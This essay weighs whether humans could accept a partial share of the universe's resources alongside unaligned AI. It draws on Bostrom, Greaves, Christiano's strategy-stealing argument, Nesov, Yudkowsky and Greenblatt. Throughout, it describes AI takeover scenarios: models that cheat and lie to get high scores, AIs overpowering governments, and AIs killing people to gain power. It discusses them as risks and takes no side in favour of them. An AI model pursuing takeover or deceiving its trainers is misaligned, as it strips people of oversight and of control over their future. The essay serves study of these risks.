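# Whether It Is Acceptable for Humans to Keep Only Part of Their Influence over the Future

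## What it means to keep part of the influence over the future

Suppose that humans permanently control 90% of the resources of the reachable universe and unaligned AI controls the other 10%. The reachable universe is the set of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could settle before cosmic expansion puts them out of reach. An unaligned AI pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend and would not endorse. People in this future could live very well, but a tenth of the resources their descendants might have used would always serve purposes that no human chose.

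Whether humans should accept keeping only part of their influence over the future is a question for both AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that pursue the aims people intend, and the ethics of the very long term. The question arises only in futures where some AI systems act outside human direction but humans survive and keep 99% of the influence over what happens, or 90%, or a very small share.

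In the example, the two sides divide flexible influence, which is power over the future that its holder can decide later how to use. Money, computing power and territory are all flexible in this sense. A fleet of probes already on its way to cover a galaxy with copies of one monument is also influence, but it is not flexible if nobody can redirect the probes.

Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want over millions of years, whereas an AI system with a fixed aim could do without it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, suggests that present ideas about value may be confused, and that people may be unable even to imagine the best possible futures. If so, keeping the ability to recognise value and steer towards it later is worth a great deal. Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with much better judgement,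 a much better ability to coordinate globally, far more technology and resources, and values that have not been corrupted along the way, but a share of the universe supplies only the resources.

Humans could wait a long time before putting their resources to good use and lose little, provided that they can still change course afterwards. No civilisation can expand faster than light, so Bostrom estimates that one would take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. A delay of several million years is short on that scale.

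### Share, level and value

Three quantities are easy to confuse. A group's share is the fraction of all flexible influence that it holds. Its level is the absolute amount of resources it commands. The fraction of attainable value is how good the whole future turns out to be, where 100% is the best future that physics and available resources allow, and 0% is a future in which humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. This zero point follows the convention in the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

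Bostrom's estimates show roughly how far apart the three can be. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives. For the accessible universe, he gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans, and 10⁵⁴ if most minds run on computers. The following comparison of four outcomes uses 10³⁴ as the total. It assumes for now that value rises in proportion to the number of good years lived, and that whatever the AI does with its part is worth nothing.

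| Outcome | Human share | Years of life that human resources could support | Attainable value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep 90% and use it as well as possible | 90% | 9 × 10³³ | 90% |
| Humans have no rivals but never leave Earth | 100% | 10¹⁸ | One part in 10¹⁶ |
| Humans keep everything and use it badly | 100% | 10³⁴ | Near 0% |
| Humans keep a billionth and use it as well as possible | 0.0000001% | 10²⁵ | 0.0000001% |

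Humans could keep all of their influence over the future and still end up with a bad one. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even then, he points out, there would be a serious risk that people choose a future that looks best at the time but is in fact dismal. For example, they might fill the universe with machines that have no conscious experience, producing enormous wealth that nobody is there to enjoy.

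The billionth share is hard to judge because it is very large in absolute terms but almost nothing as a fraction of attainable value. It would support ten million times as much human life as Earth could in a billion years. In absolute terms, the original example also looks worse than "only 10%" suggests, because the tenth that humans give up could support 10³³ years of life, a quadrillion times Earth's total.

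Both of the table's simplifying assumptions can be disputed. If value is bounded and further resources add less and less of it, the billionth might already achieve close to the maximum. The AI's part could also have value. Greaves observes that even if an AI that feels nothing took over and humanity went extinct, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind. The fraction of value achieved could therefore be higher than the human share, though it could also be lower.

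### Three senses of "acceptable"

Someone who calls the 90% outcome acceptable may mean only that it is better than the available alternatives. Suppose the choice is between a certain 90% and a gamble that gives humans everything if it succeeds and ends in extinction if it fails. If value is proportional to the share humans get, and they would use any share equally well, the gamble is better only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. In 2012 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for the total existential risk this century as fairly typical, but warned that they rely heavily on subjective judgement. A gamble with that risk of failure is worth 80–90% of the full value, so the certain 90% would be at least as good.

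In a weak sense, an outcome is acceptable if it is the lesser evil, and a person can accept it while thinking it terrible. Bostrom notes that even an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened.

A stronger claim is that 90% is good enough to stop striving for more. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule lends this some support. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed it strictly would not try to turn 90% into 100% if 90% already counted as OK. But Bostrom presents it as a rule of thumb, and in the same paper he gives a reason to go beyond it. Over an astronomically long future, small persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss, so he thinks a slightly more efficient use of resources in the long run might be well worth a temporary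 dip in welfare.

How much can still be gained depends on how well futures usually turn out when humanity survives. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) separate the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century, which they call Surviving, from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, which they call Flourishing. Multiplying the two gives roughly the expected value of the future as a whole. If Surviving is 80% and survivors typically achieve 90% of attainable value, the expected value is 72%. Making survival certain would raise it to 90%, while perfecting the surviving futures would raise it only to 80%. If survivors typically achieve 10% instead, the expected value is 8%, and certain survival would raise it only to 10%, while perfecting the surviving futures would raise it to 80%. So anyone content with a 90% share of the influence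 needs some confidence that it will yield roughly 90% of the value.

It also matters who accepts the loss. A company or a government might one day make a deal with powerful AI systems that gives up a tenth of the universe in return for peace. The deal could be the best available, and even good enough to be content with, but its makers could still have had no right to agree to it on behalf of everyone else. Bostrom mentions two views that bear on this, although he raises them as further reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. One is that public policy should come out of informed democratic deliberation by all stakeholders. The other is that each generation is a custodian with a duty to pass on what it inherited. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and who values continuity with the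 past as well as how good life is at any given time.

A democratic vote would help make such a bargain permissible, but it would not be enough, because nearly everyone affected by a permanent division is not yet alive to vote. A vote also would not make a poor bargain a good one, so "acceptable" in the sense of "permissible" has to be kept separate from the other senses.

### How large a loss makes a catastrophe

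People who write about the long-term future often use "existential catastrophe" for outcomes that humanity must avoid above almost all else. The term has no agreed threshold, so it doesn't settle whether keeping only a 90% share of the influence over the future would count as one.

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end, or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The 90% outcome is permanent by definition, so whether it is existential depends on whether the loss is "drastic". Bostrom's guidance is that a technologically mature civilisation is "dismally" flawed if it allows only a small part of the value that could otherwise have come about. He counts a civilisation that dies with the universe as a success if it first achieved "a reasonably large part" of its potential.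 Nine tenths is surely a reasonably large part, but it is unclear whether a quarter is.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In his account, humanity loses that potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord leaves the threshold vague on purpose. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, he writes that after any such event "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A loss that leaves 40% of attainable value meets only the first of these conditions, since 40% is hardly "very little". Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of the destruction of the "vast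 majority" of humanity's potential and puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", without implying that they are unimportant.

If humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, Ord would count an event that merely locked in that state as a catastrophe, however comfortable the state was. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the loss may still be catastrophic.

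Greaves's survey of definitions comes closest to putting a number on the loss. She argues that talk of "potential", properly understood, amounts to talk of expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Write V for the expected value of the future before some event, V_C for its expected value if the event happens, and V_X for its expected value if humanity goes extinct painlessly at once. The event is an existential catastrophe if

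V − V_C > α × (V − V_X)

where α is "a large fraction". Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. In a footnote Greaves calls the size of α "somewhat vague or arbitrary", and she regards this as desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. One might set it at 90%, she writes, but 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose V is 100, V_X is 0, and value is proportional to the human share. A permanent share of 90% then means a loss of 10 points, which is not a catastrophe whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%. A share of 40% means a loss of 60 points, which is a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. A share of 5% is a catastrophe at either threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a much lower cutoff, reserving "existential catastrophe" for futures of near-zero value. A follower of maxipok would make great sacrifices to prevent a future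 with 20% of attainable value if α is 50%, but would consider it an "OK outcome" if only near-zero futures count as catastrophes.

In Greaves's formula, V stands for the value one could expect beforehand, which may be far below that of the best attainable future. If the dangers ahead are so great that V is only 30 out of an attainable 100, an event that secures 90% of attainable value adds 60 points. It would qualify as an "existential eucatastrophe", a term that Greaves takes from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for events about as good as existential catastrophes are bad. The same division of the universe would therefore be a modest loss if humanity had been on course to get everything, but a large gain if it had probably been heading for ruin.

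Greaves also gives two imaginary cases that complicate the word "permanent". In one, a worldwide dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of falling. The best possible future is still possible, so on the simplest reading of "potential", humanity has lost none. Greaves still counts the takeover as a catastrophe because it shifts most of the probability to much worse futures. By the same reasoning, humans with a tiny share of influence and a slim chance of regaining the rest would have lost nearly as much as humans with no chance at all. In the other case, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes it will fall. In her view, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if people learn only later that it is permanent. Humans might therefore permanently lose most of their influence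 some time before they learned of it.

People hold four broad views on whether humans should accept a partial share of influence. Some think a large share is enough. They rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, that human groups can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, so humans who start with 99% should end with about 99%. Others would accept far less because even a tiny fraction of the reachable universe could give people lives of great abundance, though critics call that outcome permanent disempowerment. A third group rejects both views. They think humans must stay in control and that no amount of resources makes up for losing the final say over their own future. A fourth group thinks the share humans do not hold is not necessarily wasted, because AI systems and other minds may have their own claim to part of the future.

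## The view that a large share is good enough

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, makes the best-known case for being content with a large share in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might then hope, he writes, that at least 99% of the universe's resources go to things that humans like. This figure is an average over possible futures, so humans could do better in some and worse in others.

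The hope that humans can keep a large share of influence needs an argument, because a rival's small stake can grow. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay that restates Christiano's reasoning, compares humanity to an investor who has $100 and mistakenly gives half of it to a rival firm. If the rival triples its money every year while the investor only doubles hers, her share of the combined money falls from half to less than 2% within ten years. In the essay's view, permanently losing half of humanity's power would make the future half as good, which is bad but not an existential catastrophe. The real danger is that the remaining half shrinks to nothing.

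Christiano's answer comes from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it for certain games in which the players' payoffs always add up to one. If humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI, then the AI has no advantage over any of them. Each of the 100 parties should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so humans together should expect 99%.

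This view depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the premise that human groups can keep up with unaligned AIs. In Christiano's full version, for any plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, a human group of about the same size has a counterpart plan that would win it roughly as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no guaranteed win by showing that the first player could have used the same winning strategy. Christiano imagines that an aligned AI would find an equally good plan for its own side by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used, so it would not have to copy its rival's plan or even watch what its rival does.

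Humans also don't need to copy everything the AI does. Suppose it wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Its methods of earning money and acquiring computing power are worth copying, but making paperclips is not, because paperclips give their owner no further influence. If humans accidentally hand 10% of their power to such an AI and it turns all of that power into paperclips, they lose only that 10%.

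### Why humans might be able to keep up

Christiano thinks the long-run outcome depends on which futures are physically possible and how much weight different preferences carry. Groups with different preferences would all have a reason to make any change that benefits everyone, so he expects them to move over time towards efficient outcomes, where no such change is left. He admits that this is not obvious, because bargaining can fail. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, replied in the comments that Christiano was in effect assuming that coordination is easy in the long run, when it might be very hard, especially on a cosmic scale.

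Christiano thinks present decisions do little to change which futures are possible, since that depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Settling space a few decades sooner would bring more resources within reach, but the gain would be small because a few decades is short on astronomical timescales. In his view, apart from extinction, today's decisions matter mainly because they give some preferences more weight and others less.

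Much of the influence over the future comes from money and other resources, and an unaligned AI's strategies for getting these look easiest to copy. If an unaligned AI can make a fortune by designing better computer chips, an aligned AI of equal ability can do the same for the people it serves.

Some strategies depend on having allies. For example, a person might prefer to work with people who share her values, and others can copy this only if their own values are at least as common as hers. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategies, but a minority can't always copy a majority's. This helps humans if they hold 99% of the influence and hurts them if they hold 1%, so the argument supports the view that a large share is safe much better than it supports the view that a small share is.

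Politics is an even harder case. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure procedures happen to favour one set of values. People with other values cannot copy a manoeuvre that works only for that set. They might still be able to set up a different parliament with fairer rules, but Christiano is unsure whether even that would be enough.

He says he has no clean argument for the assumption but treats it as a plausible default. He lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being that people learn to build smart AI without learning to align it. For example, if every smart AI wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

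Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation for people to act basically as if it were. Some readers went through the same list and concluded that the assumption is mostly false. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on the kind of error. The argument still holds if a one-off setback reduces humans' share by two or three percentage points, but it fails if humans have even a slight persistent disadvantage. If an AI began with 1% of all influence and its influence grew 1% faster than humanity's each year, it would hold half of the total after about 460 years.

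### Lowered goalposts for alignment

If the assumption is roughly right, alignment researchers can aim for less, which Christiano calls "lowered goalposts". On the most ambitious conception of alignment, they would have to build an AI that knows what humans ultimately value and brings about the best possible future. With the lowered goalposts, they need an AI that is as good as its unaligned rivals at gathering flexible influence and that leaves humans in charge of it. Humans then keep their share and can take their time deciding how to use it. In the comments, Christiano says the natural plan for such an AI is to get into a good position to influence the world and then ask the user what to do. He thinks this is much better than having the AI estimate the user's values and optimise for those.

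*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, sets a modest goal. It is to let people build arbitrarily powerful assistants that can compete with unaligned AI and that only try to help their operators. These assistants would not be expected to prevent nuclear war or dictatorship on their own, or to make centuries' worth of progress in philosophy. They would help people work on such problems, much as a team of 1,000 competent humans could over ten years, but faster and at far lower cost.

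The FAQ gives an example in which two countries race to build powerful AI. Both keep control of their systems, which help them negotiate a treaty, and researchers use the ensuing peace to solve the deeper safety problems. In a gloomier version, the countries go to war and the winner sets up a world government, but humans are still alive and in control. The FAQ grants that the result could be a dictatorship, or a world whose rulers are too confused about philosophy to achieve most of the value available, but replies that this would still be better than a paperclip maximiser killing everyone. That reply makes the outcome acceptable only as the lesser evil. The FAQ treats how humans could go on to secure most of the universe's resources as an extremely important but separate question.

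Even keeping a large share of influence over the future is hard, because an obedient AI may serve some of its owner's aims much better than others. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger illustrates this in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* with the example of Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Suppose he has an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever he asks but is far better at making money, since profit is easy to measure. He might give it a lot of power for that purpose, or competition might force him to, and his other aims would lose out in the long run.

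Hubinger proposes a way to measure the imbalance. Take an AI system M and a goal U, and rank all possible actions by how well they serve U. Let q* be the smallest fraction for which choosing at random from the top q* of the actions would serve U at least as well as M does. The system's optimisation power for that goal, in bits, is

opt_U(M) = −log₂ q*

An AI that does as well as a random pick from the best millionth of all actions has about 20 bits of optimisation power, and one that matches a random pick from the best thousandth has about 10. Hubinger calls a training procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if the systems it produces have similar optimisation power across all the goals that people might want to give them. A procedure that yields 20 bits when the goal is profit and 10 when the goal concerns the state of the world fails this test, however obedient its systems are.

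### When a smaller share is the better bet

The case for a large share is strongest when trying to keep full control is risky. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 0 and full human control is worth 1. A policy that gives humans an 80% chance of full control and a 20% chance of losing everything has an expected value of 0.80. A second policy permanently gives up a tenth of the influence but offers a 95% chance of keeping the rest, so its expected value is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The second policy is better, even though it rules out the best outcome.

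More generally, let p be the chance of full control under the first policy, q the chance of keeping a share s under the second, and let failure be worth 0 in both. The smaller share is the better bet when

q × s > p, or equivalently s > p / q

With the numbers above, the break-even share is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. A 90% share is the better bet only if the chance of keeping it is above 89%. A 99% share only has to raise the chance of success from 80% to about 81%. But if humans already had a 99% chance of full control, no improvement in safety could make up for losing a tenth of it.

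The calculation relies on the proportional model, in which 90% of the influence yields 90% of the value, and that model may be wrong. It also assumes that the AI's part is worthless and that humans would use either share equally well. The results also depend on counting a takeover as worth exactly 0. If a takeover were instead worth −1, as bad as full control is good, the first policy would be worth 0.60 and the second 0.805.

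The gamble on full control has a larger expected loss than the compromise, in which humans give up a tenth of the galaxies within reach. If there are about 4 billion of these, a 20% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 800 million. The compromise gives up 400 million if it succeeds and has a 5% risk of total failure, so its expected loss is 580 million. Many people will balk at giving up 400 million galaxies, since no war or disaster in history has caused a comparable loss, but that concern is a stronger objection to the gamble.

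This reply works only if the alternative is that risky. If humans could recover part of the missing tenth without endangering the rest, each percentage point would bring them another 40 million galaxies, and it would be hard to justify not trying. The arithmetic can therefore show that 90% is the best option available, but not that humans should stop wanting more.

It is also unclear how humans would come to hold such a large share. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least 99%. They might gain more by working together to shut down the unaligned systems. But Shah worried most about futures in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy powerful AI anyway, and in those he expected unaligned AI to get most of the resources.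 He thought the 99% case could arise if researchers had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems appeared by accident or through malice. Humans would then be deciding whether to live with a loss that had already happened, rather than choosing a smaller share in return for safety.

### From similar influence to a good outcome

Dai also thought people were using "strategy-stealing assumption" in two senses. Christiano had explained in the comments that he meant an assumption made for the sake of argument, as in "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome." Dai replied that the assumption, as the post defines it, is only about capturing a similar amount of flexible influence. To conclude that the outcome would be OK, one must also assume that this much influence is enough, given the nature of the universe and human values. Dai suspected that people,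 Dai included, were switching back and forth between the narrow meaning and the stronger one, and suggested having two terms.

Christiano did not reply to that comment. Elsewhere in the discussion he keeps to the narrow meaning, writing that the assumption is that one can translate good plans for having a long-term impact into plans for acquiring flexible influence. Dai's criticism does not affect this claim, but it does mean that the assumption alone cannot establish that 99% is good enough. To reach that conclusion, one must also believe that humans would use their influence well and that value rises roughly in line with that influence.

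Dai describes how humans could keep their influence and still lose much of what they wanted. To do very well, they might have to make some highly consequential decisions early, as measured by how much computation they have done rather than by the date. In bargaining, for instance, a party that has already worked out what the others will do may have missed its chance to commit first. Humans who put off such decisions while their AI systems race to gather resources could wait too long. The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that most computation should not cause this problem. Studying how to bargain with other civilisations might use up the time available for these decisions, but designing a better cooling system for computers would not.

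Dai also suggested that Christiano's assumption is really the goal of making humans able to match what unaligned AI does. Christiano agreed that the goal could use a better name. Dai argued that it is worth pursuing only if it is achievable and would get people most of what they really want. Otherwise, people would do better to seek an advantage large enough to prevent unaligned AI entirely, or to get the world's governments to prevent it together. Both plans aim to keep 100% of the influence, so the choice between them and strategy-stealing depends partly on the odds in the arithmetic above.

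### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano now thinks the odds are poor. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as telling the audience that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean, for example, that AI has overpowered governments and makes the decisions in a domain humans used to control.

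Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, and he expects the risk to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, trace the danger to training methods that produce models which pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. They add that nobody can yet rely on any of the available fixes. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. He has no mathematical model behind his figures and told the audience that any number expresses a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

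The warning is about whether humans will ever reach the position that the 2019 argument assumes, with 99% of the resources and aligned AI to defend them. It also affects how small a share is worth accepting. If the chance of full control is only 50%, a policy with a 95% chance of success is the better bet as long as it leaves humans more than 53% of the influence. If the risk of takeover is 15%, the break-even share is just over 89%, so keeping 90% is barely worth it. High risk thus makes a partial share more attractive, but only if somebody can offer one, and an AI that has already overpowered the world's governments has little reason to leave humans 90% of the influence.

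Christiano's own advice, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is to pause frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready for more. By Christiano's reasoning in 2019, a delay of a few decades loses almost nothing on an astronomical scale, so a slowdown could improve humanity's chances without giving up any of its share. A slowdown that raised the chance of full control from 80% to 86% would narrowly beat the compromise worth 0.855. But waiting also has dangers. Christiano fears that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone could well steal the system or the techniques for building it.

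## The view that even a small share would do

An AI that had overpowered the world's governments might keep nearly everything for itself but still leave humans something. A single galaxy would be about one four-billionth of what is within reach. Some people would settle for that, because most of what people want for themselves, such as health, comfort, good company and a long life, takes very few resources by cosmic standards.

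*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) estimates that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are reachable, enough for something like 10³⁵ biological human lives. An average galaxy would account for 2.5 × 10²⁵ of those lives, more than two billion times as many as Earth could support over the next billion years. If the 8 billion people alive today divided one such galaxy equally, each would get about three stars on the higher estimate, or about 30 people would share each star on the lower one.

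Extra wealth and power also tend to matter less to people the more they already have. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Someone who felt the same way about galaxies would prefer one secure galaxy to a gamble on billions.

The paper builds a policy principle on this, called "epsilon-magnanimity" after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Under this principle, a society should satisfy certain values once it can do so with a minute fraction of its resources. These are values that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy and that hardly anyone opposes except because of the cost. For example, the world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size before 5% of it could give everyone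 $40,000 a year and superb healthcare. That is only about six doublings. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might bring much more growth.

In a world that rich, it might hardly matter whether a wealthy state gave away 0.1% of its income or 10%, so long as it gave something. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that making zero generosity unlikely should take priority over raising the average level of generosity. Many people today would prefer such a future, since it would satisfy wishes that now go unmet because others are more pressing. It would also be a sensible hedge for powerful actors who are unsure which moral views are right, because they could give each plausible view its due with very little of their resources.

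The principle sets a minimum, and its proponents would prefer more. It does little for people who want as many good lives as possible, because more resources could always support more lives. It is also advice about how the powerful should behave, which an AI that had seized power might ignore.

### The interests of people alive now

A small share looks most attractive on a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they go for people who already exist. On this view, nothing is lost if the 10³⁵ lives the universe could support never begin.

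Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what such a view implies about building superintelligence. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy when

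(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on how much life the technology adds. If it gave people 60 years instead of 40, the highest tolerable risk would be about 33%.

This calculation does not include how much of the universe humans keep. If 8 billion people each lived 1,400 years, they would live about 10¹³ years in total, a hundred-thousandth of what Earth alone could support. An AI could keep almost everything and still give existing people every benefit the model includes. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%, because such an AI would not necessarily kill everyone. On his numbers, even if a takeover were certain, average life expectancy would rise if more than about 3% of people survived and went on to live 1,400 years.

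One critic objected that this reasoning would suit a small group willing to let 97% of humanity die so that the other 3% could live longer. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström interprets the paper as arguing for faster AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

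Many people alive now want their children to have happy lives and humanity to continue, so a view that counted these wishes could not ignore the distant future. People who expect to live very long lives may also have a personal stake in benefits that arrive after an enormous delay, as Bostrom and colleagues observed in 2018. A share that meets everyone's present wants might therefore seem small to the same people a thousand years later.

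### Comfortable but permanently disempowered

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, expects humans to get a small share if AI development continues on its current course, and he considers this a great loss. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) describes a future in which people live as well as their relatively meagre resources allow but never control more than a tiny part of the reachable universe.

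He expects people to live well because keeping them would take few resources. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of what humans get out of them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would lack that reason to make their lives worse. Its only lasting constraints would be the available matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Running human society well would take only a fraction of whatever resources it had set aside for humans, so if it kept them at all, it might as well give them good lives.

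This requires only slight goodwill from AI systems. Nesov compares it to the concern that would probably stop humans from letting an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it safely and with very few resources. AI systems might pick up that much concern from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that only partly succeed. They would also have to keep it from fading in their successors. Nesov thinks the first AIs able to do research without human help might pause the development of stronger ones until they knew how to do it safely, which would give their own values a better chance of lasting. One commenter thought a pause unlikely and expected such AIs to keep developing stronger ones.

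People in this future could not grow beyond a certain point. Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds that develop from present civilisation, including ones that are no longer biological. Some of these might in principle become as capable as the strongest AIs, but he thinks that would take a star's worth of resources, while humans might get the equivalent of a server rack. A whole galaxy would largely meet this objection, since it might hold a star for every person now alive. A "small share" can therefore mean very different futures.

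A small share would also run out sooner. Long after the stars have burned out, protons may decay and black holes will evaporate. A civilisation with little matter in reserve would have to shrink or die out earlier than one with plenty.

Above all, Nesov thinks humanity could have had far more by waiting. He estimates that one more galaxy moves out of reach every few years, so waiting 1,000 years would lose a few hundred of the 4 billion. Building AI too soon could lose humanity nearly all of them. Other disasters might strike in the meantime, but he argues that humans would cause almost all of these, and that a world able to enforce a long pause on AI could probably prevent them too. That last claim is open to doubt, since a world that can police data centres might still fail to prevent a nuclear war. Bostrom's calculation also makes clear that, with such a long wait, everyone alive today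 would probably die before the benefits arrived. Nesov's answer is cryonics, which means freezing bodies or brains in the hope that later technology can restore the person.

Nesov has given personal estimates, not model results, of how likely these outcomes are. In August 2025 he estimated a 20% chance of extinction, perhaps a 2% chance that humans secure a significant part of the universe, and a 1% chance of futures badly at odds with what people would want on reflection. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. In September 2025 he put extinction alone at 10–30%, and extinction and permanent disempowerment together at 90–95%, or above 95% if someone builds superintelligence by 2050.

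He also points out that "humanity survives" and "humanity is doomed to disempowerment" can describe the same outcome. Two people who accept his September figures could put the chance of doom at 20% and 95%, disagreeing only about whether a comfortable life on a tiny share counts as doom. The answer depends partly on whether value is bounded.

### Whether AI would spare even a little

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that AIs would leave humans alone simply because space holds so many other resources. Earth catches only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but a stranger cannot count on Arnault to give him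 $77 just because it is such a small share of his wealth.

Humans could not count on buying the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at producing everything, but it does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but their owners sent some to glue factories because their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them.

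Yudkowsky's analogy applies only to an AI that does not care about humans. He grants that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he cared about, and that an AI that cared about humans could easily support them. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nesov agrees that an AI with no goodwill would not spare humanity. They disagree about whether AI is likely to have any, because Yudkowsky thinks developers cannot instil it.

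A commenter put the billionaire analogy to Nesov and added that humans have a poor record with indigenous peoples and with species they drove to extinction. Nesov replied that billionaires face many kinds of problems and could not afford to solve every case of each, whereas humanity as a whole would be a single, conspicuous cause that would take few resources to support. This partly answers Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault's fortune would cover only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, too few for every possible recipient. Another commenter said that people spend something on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive.

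Christiano has also argued that some goodwill is plausible. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%. In another exchange with Soares, he estimated that humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures, and saw little reason to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Soares answered that an AI could care about weak creatures in many ways, most of which would not give humans a good future. For instance, it might grant people's rash wishes and let them ruin themselves. Christiano replied that someone trying to help would normally notice if the recipients hated the help and would try something else. Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep humans and alter them rather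 than kill them. A later discussion, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), still treated the question as unresolved.

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks sparing humans would mainly delay the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. That would use up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. He puts the chance that an AI in control would have at least slight motivation to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance that slight motivation would fail to protect them at about 20%. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives roughly a 70% chance that slight motivation exists and is enough. A sceptical reader put the chance of even slight motivation at 10–15%, which would reduce the result to around 10%.

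An AI's slight motivation to protect humans could fail to save them in several ways. An impatient AI might refuse even a month's delay, and AIs racing one another might each fear falling behind if they stopped to protect humans. Greenblatt also observes that people and organisations almost never pursue tiny priorities unrelated to their main work well, even when these take few resources. Slight goodwill would also do little to stop an AI from killing people to gain power in the first place. Counting these deaths, he estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average.

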